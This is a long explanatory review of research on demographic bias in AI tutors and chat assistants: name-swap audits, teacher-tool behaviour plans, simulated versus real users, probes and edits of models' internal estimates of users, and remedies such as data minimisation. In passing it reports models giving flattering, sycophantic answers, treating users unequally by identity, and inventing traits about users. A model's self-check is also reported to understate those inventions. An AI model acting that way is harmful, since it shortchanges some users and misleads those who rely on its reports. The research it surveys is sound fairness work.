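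Using the same student for every group makes the comparison cleaner but removes differences in how real students write. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show how much this could matter, although they studied online shopping rather than tutoring. An AI agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. In EduFair-Bench, an immigrant student writes exactly like a native-born one, so the test can detect how a tutor reacts to the word "immigrant" but not to a student who is still learning English.

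EduFair-Bench also does not test whether the student can solve a new problem afterwards. This omission is common in research on AI tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that ten had measured learning by real people, and only one had tested whether that learning lasted or carried over to new material.

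## Evidence from products in use and from real users

Studies of real products and real users mostly report smaller effects than the experiments described so far. When OpenAI changed the name stored in ChatGPT, the answers almost never differed in a way that matched a harmful gender stereotype. But an audit of two AI tools for teachers reported harsher advice about students whose names are common among Black Americans. In a university trial, an AI tutor seems to have hurt one group of students more than another, but nothing in the trial indicates that a user profile was the cause.

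### Real requests to ChatGPT with different names

Eloundou and colleagues took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and had models answer them again with a different name in the user profile. A language model sorted the requests and compared the answers, so the researchers could study private chats without reading them. The October 2024 study covered two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*.

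Eloundou and colleagues found that answer quality did not differ significantly between names associated with different groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers overall. The rate was much higher for story writing, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. They also found that later training reduced such stereotypes.

If the students at a large school send 100,000 requests a year, a rate of 0.1% means that swapping a boy's name for a girl's would produce a stereotyped difference in about 100 of the answers. At a rate of 2%, if each student in a class of 25 asked for two stories, about one of the 50 stories would show such a difference. Students would be unlikely to notice in either case, because each sees only one version of the answer.

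Using real requests makes the test more realistic, but these requests also contain information about the people who wrote them. If a user mentions her husband or her job as a nurse, that detail remains when researchers change her name to John. The name may then have less influence than it would in an invented request with no other cues. The results therefore apply well to ordinary chats, where a name is rarely the only cue, but less well to a short question about fractions, which may contain no other sign of who is asking.

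OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably also affects the answers. The study covered mainly English conversations, and its gender comparison included only names typical of men and women in the United States.

### The same test on newer models

OpenAI now uses a harder version of this test when it releases a model. The system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report from April 2026, describes conversations in which the user gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley") and then makes a request ("Write a fairytale"). GPT-4o judges whether the answers to male and female names differ in a harmful, stereotyped way. OpenAI chose the roughly 600 requests because they had often produced biased answers from GPT-4o mini, and considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. It therefore divides each model's result by ten before publishing it. The last column of the table gives the published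 result multiplied by ten.

| Model | Published score (lower is better) | Score on the difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The differences between the models are small. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two models, so the scores do not show progress or decline across these releases.

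The published scores, if read as shares of answers, are around 1%, ten times the overall rate from 2024. This doesn't mean ChatGPT has become more biased, because the two tests differ. The earlier study used a broad range of real requests and stored the name in the profile, while the newer test uses requests selected for their difficulty and puts the name in the user's message. The division by ten is also only a rough adjustment, so the scores are better for comparing these four models than for estimating how often users encounter a stereotype.

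The test in that comparison uses requests that caused trouble for GPT-4o mini. A later model may find those easy but have trouble with requests that GPT-4o mini handled well, and the test would miss those problems. The published score also covers only gender, and it does not measure whether one group gets less accurate or less demanding answers.

### Behaviour plans for students

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children and families, audited AI assistants for teachers in 2025. It reported racial bias in two tools that suggest how to deal with a student's behaviour, one from MagicSchool and one from Google Gemini. Here the cue describes the student, not the teacher using the tool, but a biased answer could still affect how the teacher treats the student.

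Common Sense Media found that AI teacher tools recommended more punitive measures in behavior plans for students with Black-associated names and more supportive ones for students with White-associated names. The researchers submitted the same request about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*. Half the names in each set were male and half were female.

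In the published examples, the wording sometimes differed only slightly. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and "consistent positive reinforcement". For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan advised the teacher to define expectations clearly and teach replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

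A teacher could reasonably accept any of these plans. Responding immediately to aggression is not obviously worse than responding without escalating it, and a plan can omit positive reinforcement for many reasons. The difference is in how often such features appear, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Chalkbeat that the problem became apparent only across a large sample. Suppose that 30 of the 50 plans for White-associated names included positive reinforcement, compared with 20 of the 50 for Black-associated names. A teacher who requested one plan would often get one without positive reinforcement, whichever group the student's name suggested, and could not tell that the odds were different.

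In the same invented figures, a gap of 30 against 20 out of 50 is only just significant at the 5% level, so smaller gaps would usually go unnoticed in an audit of this size. But researchers who compare many features of the plans can expect a few to differ by chance. Chalkbeat gives examples but no counts for particular features, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. All the plans were also about one imaginary student, and repeating a case 100 times cannot show whether the pattern holds for a quiet student or one who skips lessons.

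Both companies told Chalkbeat they could not reproduce the findings. Google nonetheless turned off the Google Classroom shortcut for generating behaviour strategies, to test it further. MagicSchool pointed out that its product includes a warning about possible bias and an instruction not to enter students' names. It also said it was working with Common Sense Media to detect bias better. Torney thought companies should consider withdrawing such tools until they had improved them.

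The companies' failure to reproduce the result does not show whether it was right or wrong, because they might have used other names, a newer version of the model or a different way of deciding which plans were punitive. To resolve the disagreement, they and Common Sense Media would need to compare their complete sets of plans, scored by people who did not know the students' names. MagicSchool's advice to leave out names would remove the cue used in this audit if teachers followed it.

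### Whether people prefer answers based on their own profile

An audit can show that a profile changes an answer, but the person it describes may be a better judge of whether the change is welcome. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare models that did and did not have information about them. These people had taken part in an earlier study in 2023, in which they described themselves and rated answers from language models. In September 2025, each of them talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

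- Llama 3.1 8B with no information about the user.
- The same model after further training on the ratings that everyone had given in the earlier study.
- The same model after further training that also took account of the individual user's ratings.
- A Llama model with a user profile in the system prompt.

Participants chose their own questions, within broad subjects such as their values, a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing. The table shows how often they preferred each model's first answer and how long those answers were. If participants had picked answers at random, they would have picked each model's about 25% of the time.

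| Model | Share of choices | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 |
| No information about the user | 22.0% | 306 |
| Profile in the system prompt | 17.7% | 262 |

People chose the model that had their profile less often than the model that had no information about them. After a longer conversation, they also rated it 3.6 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100.

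The profile seems to have made answers less popular with participants mainly by making them shorter. Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Answers with a profile were 44 characters shorter than answers from the model without one. That difference alone would multiply their odds by 0.82 (1.57 to the power of −0.44), and the measured figure was 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Nobody had asked for shorter answers, and a test for stereotypes would not detect this kind of side effect.

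The type of profile may also matter. Some participants had a profile with only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status. For others, the profile also included a summary of their preferences and past conversations, written by GPT-4o. Average ratings were 52 for the demographic profile and 59 for the fuller one. Judging from the other published figures, the model without a profile also averaged about 59. Demographic facts alone may therefore have made the answers worse, and adding information about what people wanted may have offset this. Kirk and colleagues, however, describe the differences between the versions as minimal and combine them in their main analysis.

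These results apply most directly to small open models with simple prompts, and Kirk and colleagues expect profiles to work better in the leading commercial models. Because the main analysis combines all participants, it cannot show whether a profile served some groups worse than others, such as women worse than men. People also do not always prefer what is good for them. Among answers of similar length, participants rated the more flattering ones higher.

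Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways for a model to get information about them. They gave 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on their own explicit judgements or statements, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. A student might similarly be happier to tell a tutor that she wants shorter explanations than to have the tutor infer this from her school record.

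### How well simulated users predicted real ones

Many of the tutoring experiments used simulated students, and PRISM-X offers a rare comparison of simulated users with the people they represent. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

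The simulations predicted the overall results well. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did, with the model that had a profile last. When they read the real conversations instead, they swapped the top two models but otherwise kept the same order.

They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer. The table compares their rankings with each participant's own, using Kendall's tau, the measure of rank agreement described earlier. People are not perfectly consistent either, so the last row compares each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

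| Source of the ranking | Same favourite model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

A simulation can predict average ratings well and individual ratings poorly because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If it wrongly predicts that Maria will like a model and that Ahmed will dislike it, the model's predicted average rating may still be correct. In a study of equal treatment, these errors matter if they fall more heavily on one group, and a close match in overall averages would not reveal that.

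The simulated users that held their own conversations also tended to favor the model listed first. They ranked it best in 44.9% of comparisons and ranked the last model best in only 7.2%, while real people ranked the model in each position best close to 25% of the time. The simulated users also wrote polished, agreeable messages. They scored 2.3 on a ten-point scale of natural writing, compared with 7.3 for the real participants.

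Models responded to the simulated users with answers that were more flattering and considerably more opinionated than those they gave real people. If the same happens with tutors, a simulated student both judges the teaching unreliably and changes the teaching being studied. The size of this problem in EduFair-Bench is unknown because its simulated students had different instructions and ran on a different model.

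### A tutor with unequal effects and no known role for a profile

Groups of students can get different results from a tutor even if it gives them all the same answers. A randomised trial at the University of Maryland shows why the cause of such a difference is hard to identify. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of the instructors to add an AI tutor to their classes, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials selected by the instructor.

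Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in classes that taught the same course. Across all classes, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was significant only at the 10% level. In the same-course comparison, access also lowered participation in the course's online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for the others. "First-generation" usually means that neither parent completed a university degree. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the same-course comparison and across all classes. They found little evidence of a difference for most other groups.

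The trial does not show that the tutor taught first-generation students badly because it could tell who they were. It compared classes that had the tutor with classes that did not, rather than comparing versions of the tutor with and without student profiles. According to the researchers, the tutor used course materials, not students' family backgrounds.

Several other explanations would fit the results. Nearly three-quarters of the requests were for information, explanations or solutions, about 11% for practice or test preparation, and under 1% for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the tutor more often reported asking their instructors fewer questions than classmates who did not use it. If first-generation students depend more on contact with their instructors, replacing some of it with an AI tutor could harm them more, even if all students received equally good answers.

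The result may also be due to chance. The researchers randomised instructors rather than students, so the trial has fewer independent comparisons than if they had randomised students. Estimates for a subgroup are less certain than those for the whole sample, and anyone who examines many subgroups will probably find one that stands out. To test whether a profile had any effect, the university would have to give all students the tutor, include the profile for a random half, and compare the two halves separately among first-generation students and among other students.

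A tutor's design can also help groups that schools often find hard to reach. Barshay describes a second study by Liu, of a mathematics tutor called Goblins that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school students. The tutor appeared to engage English learners and students with disabilities, perhaps because they could speak to it and use Spanish or one of six other languages. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who used it less or not at all, but this may be because more motivated students used it more. Any student could benefit from speech or a choice of language, and neither feature requires telling the model which group a student belongs to.

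### Why these results look milder than the experiments

The results from ChatGPT look mild compared with the experiments in which a model wrote simpler explanations for low-income students or different comments on identical essays. Much of this contrast probably arises because OpenAI changed only the user's name. In Weeber and colleagues' experiments, names made almost no difference, while stated identities often did. We would therefore expect low rates of stereotyping with names even from a model that responds strongly to the line "The student is Black".

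Another difference is that ChatGPT's prompt discouraged the model from using the profile, while the prompts in the experiments on explanations and feedback encouraged its use.

Ordinary requests also leave less room for adaptation than teaching does. A request to debug code has a narrow range of good answers, while a story can have almost any hero, setting or ending, and stories produced the most stereotypes in OpenAI's study. Choosing a student's next problem, or deciding how much of a solution to reveal, is closer to writing a story in this respect. The audit of behaviour plans fits this explanation, since it reported differences from names alone in open-ended advice about a child. But the companies could not reproduce its results, so it only weakly supports the idea that names matter more in teaching.

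Averages hide some of the largest effects. Suppose a model produces harmful stereotypes in 2% of stories and in 0.05% of answers to each of 65 other tasks. If all 66 tasks are equally common, the overall rate is about 0.08%, but the rate for stories is 25 times as high. An average over all users can also hide a large loss for a few, such as Claude 3 Opus's loss of accuracy with the less educated Iranian user. A school whose students mostly write stories, or mostly resemble that user, would see much larger effects than the average.

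The studies also set different thresholds for what counts as an effect. Eloundou and colleagues counted harmful stereotypes, whereas the experiments on explanations counted any significant change in reading level. An explanation written half a grade lower for one group would count in those experiments but probably not in Eloundou and colleagues' study. PRISM-X instead measured how much people liked the answers. Wang and colleagues' ratings of advice suggest that people can like an answer that serves them worse.

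None of these field studies compared a working tutor with and without stated facts about its students' identities. Khan Academy's trials with real students came closest, but they tested information about learning needs rather than identity.

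## Why profiles change answers, and what has been tried to prevent it

Leaving an identity fact out of the prompt is the most reliable way researchers have found to stop it from changing an answer. Telling a model to ignore the fact helps with some models but fails or causes overcorrection in others. Training can reduce some stereotypes, but the published results come from general assistants rather than tutors. Even when the prompt leaves out identity facts, a model may infer them from the student's own writing.

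### Associations learned from text

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing, so it learns which names, groups and topics tend to appear together, including combinations that reflect stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. When users entered "44:4", the response to a user named Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, while the response to a user named Anthony described chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

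A single pair of answers could differ by chance. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models more systematically in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They asked models to fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about workers, such as a nurse whose shift was ending. The probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics, whatever the model's size. They also asked questions without giving enough information to answer them, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. Models with at least 22 billion parameters favored the stereotyped answer, while smaller ones showed almost no preference for it.

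These results fit the explanation that models learn stereotypes from their training text. Neither team tested this directly by changing that text and measuring the effect on the answers.

### Using everything in the prompt and pleasing the user

Developers train models to follow instructions and use the context they receive. Most of the context in training is probably relevant, so a model may learn to use a profile even when the question does not call for it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chat systems with memory, offers some support for this explanation. The systems often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, and the models gave those memories too much weight. The test shows that models overuse personal information, but not that training causes them to do so.

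*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stating a user's identity changes the information a model holds or only the answers it gives. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 identities. A classifier that read the model's internal calculations distinguished true answers from false ones 86–87% of the time, whichever identity the prompt stated. The researchers conclude that the identity affects which answer the model gives but leaves the underlying information intact. However, the classifier's figure is an average over ten parts of the model, which smooths out variation, so the contrast between its stable accuracy and the model's varying answers may be smaller than it looks.

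Training to please the user is a likely cause of sycophancy. Developers often reward answers that people rate highly, and Kirk and colleagues found that people rated more flattering answers higher. In *OP-Bench*, adding memories also made models' language more sycophantic. Training to please would explain why assessments of a thinker or theory followed the preference stated in a profile, but not why a model simplifies an explanation for a low-income student who has expressed no preference.

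### Internal estimates of who the user is

A model may also form an estimate of the user's identity from the conversation. Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a fact about the user from these numbers:

Estimated probability = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x values are activations, the w values are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

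Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on invented conversations with Llama 2 Chat 13B. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and read the model's activations at that point. On new conversations of the same kind, the best probes identified age, gender, education and social class correctly 94–98% of the time.

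An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore altered the estimate by adding a multiple of a group's typical pattern to the activations:

New activations = old activations + N × pattern for the group

Researchers asked 30 questions per characteristic and had GPT-4 match the answers in each pair to their groups. It matched 93–100% of the pairs correctly. In one case, the model initially suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. The test shows that a model's estimate of the user can change its answers, but not how much it usually does, because the added pattern may be stronger than any that arises in an ordinary chat.

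Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied where the estimates come from. They constructed 14,000 conversations in which users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of which are stereotypically associated with a group. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, such as a liking for miso soup, a probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

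The models rarely revealed these estimates, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers when users asked directly about their own race, gender, age or class. Tonneau and colleagues' test, which asked models to guess a user's race, may therefore have missed some internal estimates. But every round of the conversations in Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández's study contained a stereotyped item, and most students' chats would give a model less evidence about who they are.

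Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama gave the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender. A boy whose profile states his gender could therefore still get answers suited to a stereotype of girls when he asks a tutor for help with a clothing design project.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether larger changes in a model's internal activations go with larger changes in its answers. They gave five small models matched conversations with and without cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, then asked for five film recommendations. For cues associated with Black users, the size of the change in activations correlated with the change in recommendations at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the model and the measure. Cues associated with White users produced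 no significant change in any model's recommendations. But a conversation about Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black culture through its topic alone, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the model's estimate of the user's race.

### Removing identity fields

The simplest remedy is to delete race, gender and income from the profile. But the student's name, dialect and topics can still hint at them, and deleting these fields doesn't stop the system from adding traits to the profile.

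Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found in *The Personalization Mirage* that models often add details about users that their profiles don't support. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, such as a job and a hobby, then set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment. An LLM judge classified 143,616 claims about the users. On average, 31.1% had no basis in the three facts, and another 10.5% relied on stereotypes about a group. The combined rate ranged from 35% to 49% across models. A human annotator checked a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the judge on whether the claim was supported in 95% of cases.

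The rate varied by task, from 27% for gifts to 59% for apartments. Describing an unseen apartment requires inventing details, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a tutor that lists a student's interests. Still, about three-quarters of the unsupported claims were inventions rather than stereotypes, so an audit that looked only for stereotypes would miss most of them.

Asking a model to check its own claims is a poor safeguard. Qwen3-8B judged 13.0% of its claims to be unsupported, while an independent judge found 48.7% unsupported. In a trial with stored memories, nine of 12 models steadily added traits they had inferred about users, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The trial used only two invented users, and its prompt told the models to preserve earlier traits, which encouraged this result. An AI tutor that builds its own profiles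 should at least store the student's words beside each inference so that a person can check it.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

In an early test of this remedy, Ganguli and colleagues gave a model prompts in which a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a popular class. The prompts gave the student's race, sex, entrance exam score and previous grades. The researchers compared the probability of a "yes" when only the race changed. In some versions, the professor also asked for a recommendation "in no way based on the race or gender of the student".

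| Parameters | Steps of reinforcement learning | Instruction | Probability for Black students minus White students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 800 | None | About −15 points |
| 52 billion | 800 | Ignore race and gender | About +5 |
| 175 billion | 800 | None | About −3 |
| 175 billion | 800 | Ignore race and gender, and reason first | About +7 |
| 175 billion | 50 | Ignore race and gender | About −15 |
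| 175 billion | 1,000 | Ignore race and gender | About +10 |

The same instruction to ignore race left Black students at a large disadvantage after 50 steps of training, closed the gap at about 600, and gave them an advantage after 1,000. A model that favours Black students is still using race. A tutor that overcorrected in this way might give some students extra praise or easier marking.

Those models are old, but such instructions are also unreliable with newer ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on hiring decisions. Simple anti-bias prompts, which earlier studies had suggested could eliminate bias, failed when realistic details were added, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed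 by up to 12% between groups. Tutoring prompts also contain many details, so a developer should test the instruction in the full prompt that students will use.

Zhang and colleagues told three models not to assume or use the user's identity and tested them on four sets of questions. The instruction reduced the differences between identities in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set and increased them in five. Averaged over the models, differences in how often they refused harmful requests rose by 32%. In Yan and colleagues' film test, the instruction moved one model's recommendations in the wrong direction for three of six targets, but the shifts were small enough that chance could explain them.

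Telling a model that the user's profile is rarely relevant may reduce stereotyping, but the evidence from ChatGPT is indirect. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini produced harmful gender stereotypes about twice as often when the user's name was in a saved memory as when it was in the custom instructions, which come with such a statement. However, they did not test the statement separately, and the two features may differ in other ways.

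A variation on this idea is to ask the model to decide first whether it needs the personal information. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 mini, using both a profile and past conversations. The model's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 96.5 to 100, and its score for remaining balanced rose from 20.3 to 48.0. Its score for including useful options rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, far below the 86.5 it achieved without personal information. The extra step removed visible references to the user but restored little of the missing advice, so a developer who only read the answers might think the problem was solved.

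### Changing the model

People who can change a model's internal calculations can try to remove the estimate. Karvonen and Marks did this in hiring scenarios by identifying the model's internal patterns associated with race and gender and neutralising them while the model ran. Differences between groups fell below 2.5% in every scenario, and usually below 1%, with little loss of general performance.

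Yan and colleagues removed a pattern from the activations with this formula:

New activations = old activations − α × (the part that lies along the pattern)

Setting α to 1 removes the pattern exactly, and higher values reverse it. With α at 5, the share of films associated with the cued race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, while removing a random pattern had almost no effect. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points across the three models. But the edit often affected other characteristics too. In one Qwen3-8B test, removing the race pattern also reduced the share of films associated with the user's age. Yan and colleagues point out that some adaptation to age is useful, such as recommending suitable films to a child.

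Steering a model towards making no estimate of a user's identity is harder than replacing one estimate with another. Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually steer a model towards the identity a user had stated. When a user had stated none, the researchers tried to steer the model towards "no information", but its answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This matters for schools because it will often be fairest for a model to make no estimate of a student's race or income.

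Further training changes the model permanently. Fang and colleagues, who had found that user profiles impaired models' understanding of emotions, created a training set from general questions and randomly assigned profiles. For each question, they paired a correct answer that stated the profile was irrelevant with an incorrect answer. They then trained two small models on 500 pairs each using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

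| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, before | After | Qwen3 1.7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged minus disadvantaged users | 5.5 points | −2.3 points | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Understanding of emotions | 53.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 55.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 58.8% |

The gap shrank in both models, although in Gemma it also reversed. Fang and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant profiles may have improved general reasoning. But every preferred answer was correct and every rejected one was incorrect, so the models may have just learned to answer more accurately. Training on the same pairs without profiles would show how much of the improvement came from learning to ignore profiles. The lower scores for following instructions are a concern for tutoring, where a model must ignore a student's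 race but still act on an instruction to read text aloud.

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared four much larger models before and after reinforcement learning, using 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. The final models may also have had other safeguards, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole reduction. The comparison covered only stereotypes linked to users' names. Training that makes a model treat users named Melissa and Anthony alike might have no effect on the difficulty of the problems it chooses for a student whose profile mentions a low income.

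### Passing on only the facts the task needs

Engineers call this data minimisation. Zhang and colleagues built a version with three steps:

1. One program finds statements of identity in the user's message, and a language model checks whether removing each statement would change the information needed for the answer.
2. A language model rewrites the message without the irrelevant statements, and the main model answers the rewritten version.
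3. If the product offers personalisation, a model may adjust the style for the user, and a final check rejects any version that changes the meaning.

They tested the first two steps with 18 identities. For each identity, they measured how far the model's score was from the average over all 18, then averaged these distances. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over three models.

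| Test | No remedy | Instruction to ignore identity | Irrelevant identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Removing the identity statements from the prompts reduced the differences in all 12 combinations of model and test, by 51% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues give an average reduction of 77%, though the mean over the 12 combinations is 69%. Most of the original differences were small, and some were probably due to chance or wording. Without the identity statements, the 18 prompts are almost identical, so those harmless differences disappear too. The percentages therefore do not measure how much unfair treatment the method prevented.

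Removing mentions of identity from the questions did not make the answers worse. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.5% on TruthfulQA with the rewritten questions and 80.3% with questions that had never mentioned an identity. People who checked 500 rewrites agreed with 98.8% of them. One faulty rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

A tutoring product could do this more easily, because a school profile usually stores each fact in a separate field. For a fractions question, the software could give the model the student's last mistake, reading level and entitlement to have text read aloud, and leave out race, gender and family income. A question about financial aid might need the income field. This design is still a proposal for tutors, because Zhang and colleagues tested mostly factual questions and only identities that were explicitly stated. Khan Academy's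 trials suggest that information about learning needs can help students without any mention of race or income.

### Letting students see and edit their profile

Chen and colleagues gave 19 people a chatbot with a dashboard showing the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and social class. Users could change an estimate and regenerate the answer. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but the study was too small to show whether this gap holds more widely.

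The dashboard helped people notice bias. When one man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his social class to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Users can correct a mistaken estimate, but a girl should not have to tell a tutor that she is a boy to get a fuller explanation. One participant also thought people with little money might feel uncomfortable selecting a low social class.

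Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their chats. Participants considered 77% accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some wanted to correct an inference, such as a lasting habit inferred from one request. Others accepted that an inference was true but wanted to limit who could use it. On a five-point scale, their average comfort with an inference being used was 3.75 for the AI company and 2.58 for advertisers.

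All these participants were adults, and neither study measured whether editing a stored profile makes answers fairer across groups. An editing screen also relies on students to notice errors and know which facts matter, so it is more useful for correcting individual mistakes than for preventing stereotypes.

### A check before release

Fang and colleagues recommend that developers test for differences between groups before adding profiles to prompts, but they do not say how large the test should be. A suitable test for a mathematics tutor would start with 600 student messages, including requests for explanations, wrong answers that need a hint and requests for another problem. The developer would place each message in the complete prompt the product uses and collect five answers for each version of the prompt.

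| Part of the test | Versions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controls: needs without identity, the same prompt reworded, an added irrelevant line, and no needs | 4 | 12,000 |
| One stated fact: girl, boy, Black, Hispanic, White, low income, high income, first language Spanish, first language English | 9 | 27,000 |
| Names associated with Black girls, Black boys, White girls and White boys, with five names per group | 4 | 12,000 |
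| Several advantages or several disadvantages together | 2 | 6,000 |

The stated facts form the main test because Weeber and colleagues found larger differences with explicit cues than with implicit ones. Before looking at any answers, the developer would choose five comparisons: girls with boys, Black with White students, Hispanic with White students, low with high income, and Spanish with English as a first language. For each answer, a judge that cannot see the profile would answer four yes-or-no questions:

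- Is the mathematics correct and complete enough for the request?
- Does the answer address the student's actual mistake or question?
- Does it leave an important step for the student?
- Is the work at the student's grade level?

Five comparisons on four measures give 20 tests. The number of messages needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, is approximately:

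Messages = 14.9 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ (repeats × gap²)

Here p is the share of answers that get a "yes". The test needs the most messages when p = 0.5. With five repeats and a gap of five percentage points, the formula then gives 14.9 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 0.0025), or 596 messages. With 100 messages, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. The formula assumes the gap is similar for every message. If it varies widely, the developer needs more messages rather than more repeats.

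Teachers should also score 50 answers from each of the 13 versions in the first two rows, without seeing the profiles. Comparing their scores with the judge's would show whether the judge makes more mistakes with one group's answers.

A significant gap between groups should delay the release. The developer could then remove the field that caused it and repeat the test. With 600 messages, the developer could rule out a true gap of five points only if the measured gap were about one point or less. If the answers are no different between the versions with and without needs, the fix has gone too far and the tutor has stopped adapting to what students know. The developer should repeat the check whenever the model or the system prompt changes.

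## When different treatment of students is unfair

A good tutor gives different students different help, such as describing graphs to a blind student, so equal treatment cannot mean identical answers. Whether a difference is unfair depends on what counts as equal, and people who agree about the facts can disagree about that. The law settles only part of the question. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, it covers differences based on race much better than those based on family income.

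### Three standards of equal treatment

A same-answer standard requires a tutor to respond in the same way to the same work, whoever wrote it, apart from random variation. An equal-quality standard requires the tutor to meet every student's needs equally well, which can mean giving different answers. An equal-outcome standard requires that groups of students end up learning equally well, whatever answers the tutor gives.

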